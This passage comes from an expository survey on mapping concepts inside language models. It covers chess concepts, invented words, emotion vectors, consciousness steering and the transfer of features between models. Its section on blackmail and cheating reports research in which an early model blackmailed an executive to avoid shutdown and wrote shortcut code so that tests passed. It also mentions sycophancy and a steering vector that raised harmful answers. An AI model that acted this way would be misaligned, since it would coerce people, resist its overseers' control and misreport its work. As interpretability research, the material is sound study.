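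The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero moves. The researchers acknowledge that the participants may simply have learned to look for strange moves, but doubt that players this experienced would be so easily influenced. The test with the earlier version of AlphaZero did include such a control. Training on a concept's positions helped more than training on random ones, even when the test positions were random, so some of the benefit was general.

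One concept shows how hard labelling can be. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, then retreats the bishop and later gives up its queen for two less valuable pieces. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square, without provoking the pawn move. After studying the concept, the grandmaster improved from zero to two out of four. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, and concede that it is unclear exactly what its examples have in common. An atlas entry for it would have to rely on the vector and a set of example positions.

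### New words for models and people

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for model concepts that existing words don't capture. A long description might be possible, but it would be hard to combine with other ideas, just as it would be awkward to discuss houses without the word "house". A new word also discourages people from assuming that a model's concept is the same as the nearest human one.

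One method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's initial vector, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. To capture Gemma's own concept of a good answer, researchers had it score its answers, then trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for "extremely good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma wrote answers that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for "extremely not good" answers, the average was 3.2, although training had never included "not".

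Hewitt and colleagues also argue against an exhaustive map of a model's features and circuits. They point out that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand how it works. This objection is strong against a map that only lists parts, and weaker against an atlas that records effects and groups related units under one concept. Still, it is a good reason to begin with concepts people would use often.

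A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and short answers. On average, the words moved Gemma-3-4B 92 percent of the way from its default behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, had another model summarise its answers, and put the summary into the prompt in place of the word. The summaries moved Gemma 83 percent of the way on average, so the model could often describe what it had learned.

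Some of Gemma's descriptions worked without making sense to people. It offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms "machine-only synonyms". An atlas that accepted any label with the right effect on a model could fill up with them, so people also need to test whether a label helps them predict what the model will do.

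These seven concepts already have ordinary names. A harder concept was an answer that is more probable, according to Gemini, than a reference answer. Using the new word produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a prompt with five examples. This shows that a word can stand for a concept that is difficult to explain, but a human reader can't tell from the word which answers qualify. To learn that, the reader would need examples and practice, as the grandmasters did.

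## Concepts shown to drive behaviour

Emotions already have ordinary names, unlike AlphaZero's chess concepts, and one study covers enough of them to resemble a finished region of an atlas. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked what activates them. They also tested whether some of these vectors affect the model's preferences and its tendency to cheat or resort to blackmail.

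### From stories to vectors

The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, or 205,200 stories in total. They used the same topics for every emotion, so the vector for grief is less likely to represent hospitals or funerals.

They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is

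v = (average over its stories) − (average over all emotions)

This is a difference of means with the other emotions as the contrast, so anything all the stories share, such as being fiction about feelings, cancels out.

The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions along which these activations varied most. They projected enough of these directions out of every emotion vector to account for half of the variance in the neutral activations. The main findings also held without this step. Most analyses use a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

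Similar emotions had similar vectors. The direction along which the vectors varied most correlated with human ratings of *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81, and the direction with the second-most variation correlated with ratings of *arousal* (intensity) at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, because they would expect a simple model of word meanings to show much the same structure.

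### Scenarios that never name the emotion

A vector made from stories about fear might respond only to frightened vocabulary, so the researchers wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, a user unemployed for 18 months has just received an eviction notice. In another, a user's daughter has taken her first steps. They measured the activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply, and the vectors for the implied emotions generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active in all 12 cases, perhaps because the model was about to write a sympathetic answer.

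A stricter check varied only the dose in the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from safe to life-threatening. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. In a second version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the doses, but in late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger one. The vector evidently tracks the meaning of the situation rather than the user's tone, which was equally cheerful at both doses.

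It is harder to tell whose emotion a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from that of the reply. The vectors' activity at the end of the message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their activity at the colon just before the reply, so the model distinguished the two emotions. The researchers found no lasting record of the Assistant's own emotional state in these vectors. A vector tracks whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, such as a character's emotion when Claude writes a story. A high reading for "desperate" could therefore reflect the emotion of a user, a fictional character or the Assistant.

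### Preferences between activities

For the first causal test, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. They used the choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, using the rating system from chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

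The researchers then measured the emotion vectors while the model read each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. To test whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers added one vector at a time to the tokens of half the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303.

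On the usual Elo scale, the chance that activity A beats activity B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their scores. An activity that gains 212 points would win 77 percent of its comparisons with one that it used to tie with. An activity that loses 303 points would win 15 percent.

The researchers steered with vectors for 35 emotions. The better a vector's activity had predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85. This agreement is reassuring because many vectors in AxBench detected a concept well but steered badly. However, the steering was strong. Each vector was half as long as a typical activation, enough to turn an activation at right angles to it by about 27 degrees. Steering the words of an option may also change what the model takes that option to be like without changing its general preferences.

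### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes two tests of harmful behaviour. The first is the blackmail scenario from the J-lens study, in which an email assistant can avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an executive's affair, which it learns about from company emails. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of cases, while the released model rarely does.

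The "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's pleading emails, and it peaked as the model weighed its options and chose blackmail. Steering with "desperate" increased the rate of blackmail, and steering with "calm" reduced it. According to the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the rate rose to 72 percent when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0 percent when they did the opposite.

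Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. An atlas entry for anger therefore has to give the effect at each strength. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail.

The second test gave the model programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. In one, it had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and worked only for such lists. Passing tests without doing the task is called *reward hacking*. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" increased reward hacking, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Sofroniew and colleagues also report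 a causal effect on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily.

Reducing "calm" filled the model's text with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Increasing "desperate" led to just as much cheating, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. Those composed cases contained no desperate words that could have caused the cheating, which answers part of Nanda's objection that an intervention may change what a model does only by changing the words it writes.

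An atlas entry based on these results might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | The concept of desperation |
| Location | Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two thirds of the way through the model |
| Unit | One direction, from stories about desperation compared with stories about other emotions |
| Activated by | An eviction notice, repeated failure at a task, a shrinking token budget, other people's desperate emails |
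| Effect | Makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and increases blackmail and reward hacking |
| Failures | Does not show whose desperation it is, and does not track the Assistant's state over time |
| Evidence | Stories by the same model, messages that imply the emotion, and steering, with the blackmail test on an early snapshot |

### A concept of an emotion and an emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they add that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those in a human brain. They also say that emotion concepts have no special status among the concepts a model represents; the same method could extract a vector for hunger.

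Goldenberg and Gross think even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. In people, an emotion changes how the mind works as well as what it produces. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares the body to act. They see no such change in Claude, whose emotion vectors influence its output much as any other feature of the context does. They also point out that brain imaging has not found a consistent signature for each human emotion, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of the word's meaning than like fear.

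The second point is a good reason to call the entry "the concept of desperation". The first is less certain, because the study mostly measured what Claude wrote and preferred. A transformer's attention weights depend on its activations, so steering with "afraid" could make the model attend more to threatening parts of a text. Researchers could measure this directly. The entry is useful whatever they find, because the blackmail rate still changes.

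### Repeating the study on open models

Other researchers have repeated parts of the study on open models. The most careful attempt, Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), used Google's Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant. Hollowell had Claude write another 205,200 stories to the same design and kept every setting disclosed in the original study. For *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a smaller set of stories, then tested each model on both sets.

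The table gives correlations with human ratings. For the last two models, they come from whichever layer gave the best result.

| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.17 with Apertus's stories, 0.45 with Gemma's |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.21 with Apertus's stories, 0.41 with Gemma's |

Valence replicates well. Whether arousal replicates depends on the stories used, and Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated even in Gemma 2, because it appeared only in later layers and only with the full list of emotions. Much of the structure was already present in Gemma 2's initial token vectors, where the correlation with valence was 0.48.

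Hollowell also found that labelling vectors by the tokens that activate them most can be misleading. At least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. Even in documents that contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1 percent of the time.

Neither of these studies changed a model's behaviour, and attempts to do so were much less successful. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B. The intended emotion had the highest score in 9 of the 12 scenarios, and the vectors predicted the model's preferences about as well as in Claude. But steering with "content" lowered the Elo scores of the steered activities by an average of 4.6 points, whereas "blissful" had raised them by 212 in Claude. The effects were consistently reversed in sign across 35 emotions. Hong attributes this to Llama's safety training, which would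 make the model reject unsafe activities more strongly under positive steering. The effects may be small because Hong steered a single layer, while the original study steered several.

*Gemotions*, a replication on a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B, repeated the blackmail test with 100 trials per condition. It reports a blackmail rate of 86 percent without steering, 89 percent with added desperation, 91 percent with calm subtracted and 82 percent with calm added. The rates are in the expected order, but even the largest gap, nine points, is slightly less than two standard errors. The starting rate of 86 percent also left little room for an increase.

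Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed emotion directions instead of adding them. They took eight emotions from an existing set of labelled texts and asked two small Qwen models whether tweets were positive or negative. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random directions in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. They adjusted each removal to change the activations by the same amount, so a bigger disturbance doesn't explain the extra loss. On film reviews the differences were about 0.6 points and could have been chance. The models seem to use something in these directions to judge sentiment, but it may not be specific to emotion.

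So the arrangement of emotion concepts is common to several models, while the strong effects on harmful behaviour come from Claude alone.

### Good and bad states

Open models provide better causal evidence for valence itself. In the preference and blackmail experiments, a vector was active while the model chose or wrote. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, asked whether a vector can still affect a choice after researchers switch it off.

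Berg and Kaiser built a valence vector from short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread. The model then visited two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and described each six times. They steered the model only during its visits to one of the zones. They then turned steering off and asked the model where it would like to continue.

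Models tended to choose the zone they had visited under positive steering. The text could easily have caused this, because a steered model writes happier descriptions and can read them when it chooses. In a second version, Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write all its descriptions without steering, and added the vector only while it reread the passages about one zone. Rereading fills the model's *cache*, the stored keys and values that attention uses to look back at earlier tokens. The visible text was the same in every condition, and only the cache differed.

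If p_S is the probability of choosing the steered zone and p_U that of the other, then

margin = log p_S − log p_U

effect = margin with the steered cache − margin with the ordinary cache

If a model gave the two zones equal probabilities with the ordinary cache, and 60 and 40 percent with the steered one, the effect would be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In five of the seven models, the effect rose clearly as the steering became more positive. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so steering had not just drawn attention to one name. Vectors for contrasts such as indoors and outdoors had smaller effects in these five models.

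In OLMo-2-32B, an open model with published checkpoints, the link between valence and choice grew mainly during *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour better responses over worse ones. The link was nearly absent before post-training and still small after the model had learned to imitate good answers. The valence vector hardly changed over these stages. A concept can therefore exist in a model well before it affects the model's choices, so an atlas entry for a base model may list no effect for a vector that strongly affects the finished assistant.

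Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo a tool that cancelled any active steering, without telling the model what the steering did. OLMo used the tool on about 35 percent of turns under full negative steering, 7 percent under random vectors, and 4 to 5 percent under positive steering. It did not clearly seek out positive steering. In this test the model could read the text it had written while steered, so it may have been reacting to its own gloomy words. Berg and Kaiser say that none of this establishes experience of any kind.

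Subtracting a concept's vector may not produce the opposite concept. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes steering a model with a direction for pain. As the strength increased, the model's statements moved from loneliness and hurt to desperation and shame, and finally to nonsense. With the sign reversed, the statements mixed calm with concern. People building an atlas need to test both signs of a direction before they name either end.

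### Other people's choices

A model that predicts what someone else will choose needs to represent what that person knows. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a woman called Maya made them instead of the model. Steering the passages about Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits did. The ratios between the two effects were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models.

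The next experiment included both visitors, Maya and the model, in one conversation. Steering Maya's visits affected predictions of her choice more than steering the model's visits did, and the reverse was true for the model's own choice. This suggests that the models kept some record of who had been where. But steering also moved predictions of the choice of Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it moved the model's own preference.

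Sam has no reason to prefer either place, so a model that kept his knowledge separate from its own should have predicted no preference. Berg and Kaiser suggest this may be a failure of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The steered state seems to become mainly a property of the zone. If so, "a place that is good" would describe what the cache stores better than "a good experience that I had".

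### A consciousness vector with side effects

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly looked for the effects they expected. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested for a much wider range of effects in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They computed a vector as the difference of means between answers in which a model says it is conscious and answers in which it denies this. They added this vector to one Llama and two Gemma models, then asked the models about animals, God, ghosts, happiness and much else.

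Part of the study used 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The table shows three of them on a scale from −1 to +1:

| Question | Without steering | With steering | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there life after death? | −0.73 | +0.53 | +0.61 |
| Do you believe in God? | +0.03 | +0.52 | +0.58 |
| Do you have control over your life? | +0.10 | +0.46 | +0.54 |

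The models' answers about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom moved closer to people's, and the models reported more happiness and satisfaction. Their scores on tests of reasoning and theory of mind did not change significantly. A separate intervention that weakened the models' safeguards moved answers in the same direction, but less. Kim and colleagues conclude that training a model not to claim consciousness also suppresses ordinary human beliefs, though they have not shown that the claims about consciousness cause the other changes.

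Kim and colleagues measured closeness by the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's, which can fall even if steering only makes the model's answers more random. This is because the measure heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to a common answer. If 60 percent of people say yes to a question and a model says yes with a probability of 5 percent, the divergence is 1.14. If steering made the model say yes or no with equal probability, the divergence would fall to 0.02, although the model would have learned nothing about people. More random answers can't explain the result for the question about life after death, where the average answer changed sides.

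Other results look less human. Kim and colleagues asked how far various things have minds of their own, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Rated things | Without steering | With steering | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

Before steering, the models' ratings nearly matched people's for every category except animals. After steering, the models rated every category about 7, and most of the difference between their ratings of animals and machines disappeared. A vector that made the models' judgments about minds more like people's would have preserved that difference.

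A simpler explanation is that the vector makes a model say yes. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested this on another Llama model and a newer Qwen model, using a vector built from the same public set of examples. In Qwen, adding the vector instead of subtracting it raised the model's ratings of its own mental attributes, such as having feelings, by 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 9, and its ratings of plainly false claims, such as that it holds a passport, by 3.4 points. General knowledge was unaffected. Guan argues that the vector mixes being conscious with affirming anything about oneself because nearly every example in the set concerns a mental attribute.

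Guan used different models from Kim and colleagues, whose vectors may be cleaner. But Kim and colleagues' survey scoring counts agreement with the idea behind each question as positive, so a general tendency to agree could produce many of the same shifts, including the rise in reported happiness. The models may really connect consciousness with religion and well-being, or the examples used to build the vector may have mixed consciousness with agreement. Researchers can't tell which from the side effects alone. They could build a second vector from pairs such as "I hold a passport" and "I do not hold a passport", project it out of the consciousness vector, and repeat the survey. If the answers about God and happiness still shifted, the link would be much more likely to come from the models than from the examples.

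## Carrying an atlas from one model to another

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model's activation vectors have different axes and often a different number of dimensions. If every release needs new dictionaries, labels and interventions, an atlas will usually describe a model that people have stopped using. If different models represent concepts in similar ways, researchers could reuse much of the atlas and would only have to locate each concept in the new model.

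### Whether models converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even if the models differ in architecture, training data or type of input, because they all model the same world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

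Nobody can compare two models' activations number by number, so researchers compare how each model relates the same inputs to one another. The most common measure is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA):

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. CKA is 1 if the two models' similarities between inputs are the same up to a constant factor. Another measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

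CKA can rise with model size even when the activations are unrelated. Wider activations overlap more by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best score. In Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the correction is to shuffle the inputs so that they no longer correspond, repeat the whole analysis many times, and find a threshold c that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. Then

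corrected score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c)

with negative values set to zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.44. Both have a corrected score of 0.29, so the apparent convergence disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them.

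The dispute has continued since. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, looked beyond close neighbours by comparing the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs. The networks from different models increasingly contained the same links, but the links' lengths matched much less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting for taking the maximum score over layers can by itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question.

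Two current language models can share atlas entries if they agree well enough, whether or not similarity keeps rising with scale. Most of this dispute concerns vision models paired with language models, but Murphy and Brostow (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They computed J-lens vectors, the directions that make a model more likely to say particular words, for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families. Using a version of CKA that corrects for chance, they found that similarity between families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64, so much of the agreement is already present in the models' output vocabularies. Similarity stopped rising with model size at about a billion parameters.

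Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, reached a less favourable result with 16 language models and 800 reasoning problems. They split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models with random weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612), so a high CKA score can come from the architecture or the shared input rather than from learned concepts.

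Murphy and Brostow averaged a word's effect over many contexts, while Usama and Chang compared activations on particular problems. The concept of Paris could easily have the same effect on the output of two models that use it in different situations. An atlas of one model could then be a safer guide to where a concept is located in another model than to how that model reasons with it.

### Atlas-Alignment

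*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to reuse an atlas. Its atlas consists of labelled SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, in one version with about 16,000 features and another with about 65,000. The team mainly interpreted the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, working with the MLP neurons of each.

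They ran one million short text sequences, averaging 30 tokens, through Gemma and Llama. Half of the sequences served to fit the map and half to test it. For every sequence, they kept only the highest activation of each feature or neuron, a step called *max pooling*. This produces two tables, A_c for the atlas and A_s for the new model, with one row per sequence. They scaled each row to length one and looked for the matrix T that minimises

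‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖²

subject to TTᵀ = I. This is the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*. The condition on T means that, within the part of the space it matches, the map may rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. In words, the method turns the atlas until its activations line up as closely as possible with the new model's activations on the same texts.

Suppose the atlas has only two features, chess and dreams, and the new model has two neurons:

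| Text | Atlas (chess, dreams) | New model (neuron 1, neuron 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A chess report | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A dream diary | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| A dream about chess | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.14, 0.99) |

Rotating every atlas activation by 53 degrees gives the new model's activation exactly:

neuron 1 = 0.6 × chess − 0.8 × dreams

neuron 2 = 0.8 × chess + 0.6 × dreams

The two rows of coefficients are the rows of T. Each one describes a neuron in terms of labelled features.

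To look up a concept, the researcher writes a *concept query* q, a vector with one entry per atlas feature. The query can contain a 1 for each feature with a relevant label, or it can be the average atlas activation over texts about the concept. After scaling each row of T to length one, the researcher computes

s = T × q / ‖q‖

In the example, the query for chess is (1, 0), so s is (0.6, 0.8). Neuron 2 is the better match for chess. The vector s can also steer the model. Puri and colleagues add λs to an activation and then rescale the result to the activation's original length. With λ = 1, the activation for the dream diary becomes (−0.2, 1.4), and rescaling turns it into (−0.14, 0.99), which is the activation for a dream about chess.

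They compared this rotation with four other maps. Covariance and correlation score each neuron by how it varies with each atlas feature across texts. Linear regression allows any linear map, including one that stretches. SemanticLens describes a neuron by the average atlas activations on the texts that activate it most. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Llama with the smaller atlas:

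| Method | Ranking texts | Finding neurons | Steering from labels | Steering from example texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Linear regression | 0.17 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Covariance | 0.23 | 0.16 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Correlation | 0.23 | 0.25 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.80 | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| Rotation | 0.49 | 0.97 | 41.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama's own vectors | | | | 37.8 |

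The first column measures how well a translated feature ranks the texts that activate the original feature above other texts. The rotation's average precision is 0.49, ten times the random level, but many wrong texts still rank near the top.

The second column is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right neuron comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on. A score of 0.97 is nearly perfect, but the test covered easy cases. Puri and colleagues kept only 454 neurons that had reliable descriptions and that responded more strongly than any other neuron to sentences written from those descriptions. The random score they report matches what ranking 454 items would give, so they apparently ranked each neuron against the 453 others rather than against the roughly 14,000 in its layer.

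For steering, GPT-4o mini judged whether each text expressed the concept. The score is the increase that steering achieved at its best strength, as a percentage of the possible increase. With queries made from labels, the rotation had little effect in any single layer before layer 30, where it scored 31.0. Queries made from example texts also worked in the middle layers, though that experiment used different strengths too. Their average score over five layers was within 5.6 points of the average for vectors computed in Llama itself. The widest gap was at layer 19, where Llama's own vectors scored 51.1 and the translated ones 36.7. None of these scores penalises incoherent text, which the researchers often got when steering with a single feature.

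The poor results for linear regression are probably weak evidence about linear maps in general. Its retrieval score fell from 0.85 with 10,000 texts to 0.03 with 500,000, which suggests that the unrestricted fit was unstable. The rotation's score rose steadily with more texts, reaching 0.94 by 50,000.

### What a borrowed atlas leaves out

A query can only combine concepts that are in the atlas. Llama 3.1 8B is about three times the size of Gemma-2-2B and may well represent concepts that Gemma does not, and Gemma's SAE misses some of the concepts that Gemma does represent. The map doesn't show either gap, because it describes every Llama neuron in terms of Gemma's features even when none of them corresponds to it. Users therefore need to set a minimum similarity and treat a concept as missing if its similarity is lower.

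Mistakes in the labels also carry over to the new model. If absorption has stopped a "bird" feature in Gemma from responding to eagles, the map will search Llama for a match to birds other than eagles, and the result will still be labeled "bird". Tests that use only the atlas's own labels and activations can't reveal these errors, so someone has to write fresh examples and run them through the new model.

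Max pooling loses the position of every activation. The map can show that a sentence activates both a feature for fear and a neuron in Llama, but not whether they respond to the same word. It could therefore confuse two concepts that tend to occur in the same sentences, such as chess and tournaments.

A single search result may also make a feature's location look more definite than it is. The best match for the chess feature was in layer 3 of the base Llama, layer 25 of the instruction-tuned version and layer 19 of the version trained on R1's outputs. Many layers probably contain neurons that respond to chess, and small differences determined which one ranked first. This is more likely than further training having moved chess up 22 layers and then down six. For an atlas, a list of good matches would be more useful than the top match alone.

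### Moving one concept at a time

Researchers who need only a few concepts can move individual vectors between models without an atlas. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, did this for 11 concepts and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran the same texts through two models, used least squares to fit a matrix that predicts the second model's activations from the first's, and multiplied the first model's concept vector by that matrix.

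For happiness, GPT-4o mini rated the emotion in Llama 2's answers from 0 to 10:

| Vector added to Llama 2 | Happiness score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.56 |
| Llama 2's own | 8.52 |
| Moved from Qwen2 | 9.16 |
| Moved from Llama 3.1 | 8.92 |
| Moved from Qwen2, with a map fitted to texts about another concept | 6.34 |
| Moved from Llama 3.1, with a map fitted to texts about another concept | 5.72 |

The moved vectors seem to work better than Llama 2's own, but the researchers set the steering strength for happiness by hand, so small differences mean little. The last two rows matter more for an atlas, which needs one map for all its concepts. With a map fitted to texts about something else, the Qwen2 vector kept only about a fifth of its effect. Huang and colleagues still regard their maps as general, because most such vectors moved the output in the intended direction. A broad sample of text,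 like the one used in *Atlas-Alignment*, is probably a better basis for a general map than examples of one unrelated concept.

They report that vectors moved with a map fitted to the right concept failed in only 4 of 216 cases. Their published scores show more failures, with 10 of 108 results worse than no steering. The map is clearly necessary, though. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have activations of the same length, so a vector from one can be used directly in the other, but doing this mostly pushed the model's choices towards chance.

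Vectors can also move from small models to large ones. A vector for harmfulness made Qwen2-0.5B give harmful answers at most 54 percent of the time, but after it was mapped to Qwen2-7B, it made that model give them 88 percent of the time. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved a probe from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million and got accuracy similar to that of a newly trained probe. Whole SAEs did not transfer without additional training. Moving vectors and probes this way would allow researchers to look for concepts in a small model, where experiments take less computation, and check the results in a large one.

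### Separate maps for reading and steering

A vector used to read a concept and a vector used to change it need different maps between models. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and model B's activations are the same as model A's except that the first number is doubled. Moving A's activation by (1, 1) then corresponds to moving B's by (2, 1). But a probe that adds A's two numbers must halve the first number when applied to B, so its direction becomes (0.5, 1). Using (2, 1) as the probe would give the first number four times too much weight. The two maps are the same if B's activations are a rotation of A's, because a rotation doesn't stretch anything.

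*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps a steering vector with the same formula it uses for a whole activation, including the constant added to every activation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, omit the constant, which cancels because a steering vector is a difference between activations.

Sadeghi and Becker used the right rule for each purpose on three recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted the maps to neutral text and tested them on truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers had set in advance. If the tendency is real, the "activated by"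 field of an atlas entry will generally transfer better than the "effect" field.

Steering can still transfer well between spaces defined by their effects. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two language models' J-lens vectors on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotation had 92 percent of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. Rotations even worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from a Llama model trained only on text, rotated it into a vision-language model, and added it to a photograph of a dog. The model then answered that the photograph showed an elephant, although the researchers had fitted the rotation without using either word.

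Some concepts transfer poorly. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66 percent of the time, hardly better than the 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. Whether an answer will be correct depends on the model giving it, whereas a concept about the world, such as chess, has the same examples for every model.

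### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is an easier case, because the new model starts from the old one's weights and usually keeps the same axes. Researchers can try the old vectors and neuron descriptions without first building a map between the models. Shone and Dunlap's finding that fine-tuning mostly reused existing neurons suggests that many of the atlas's entries will still hold.

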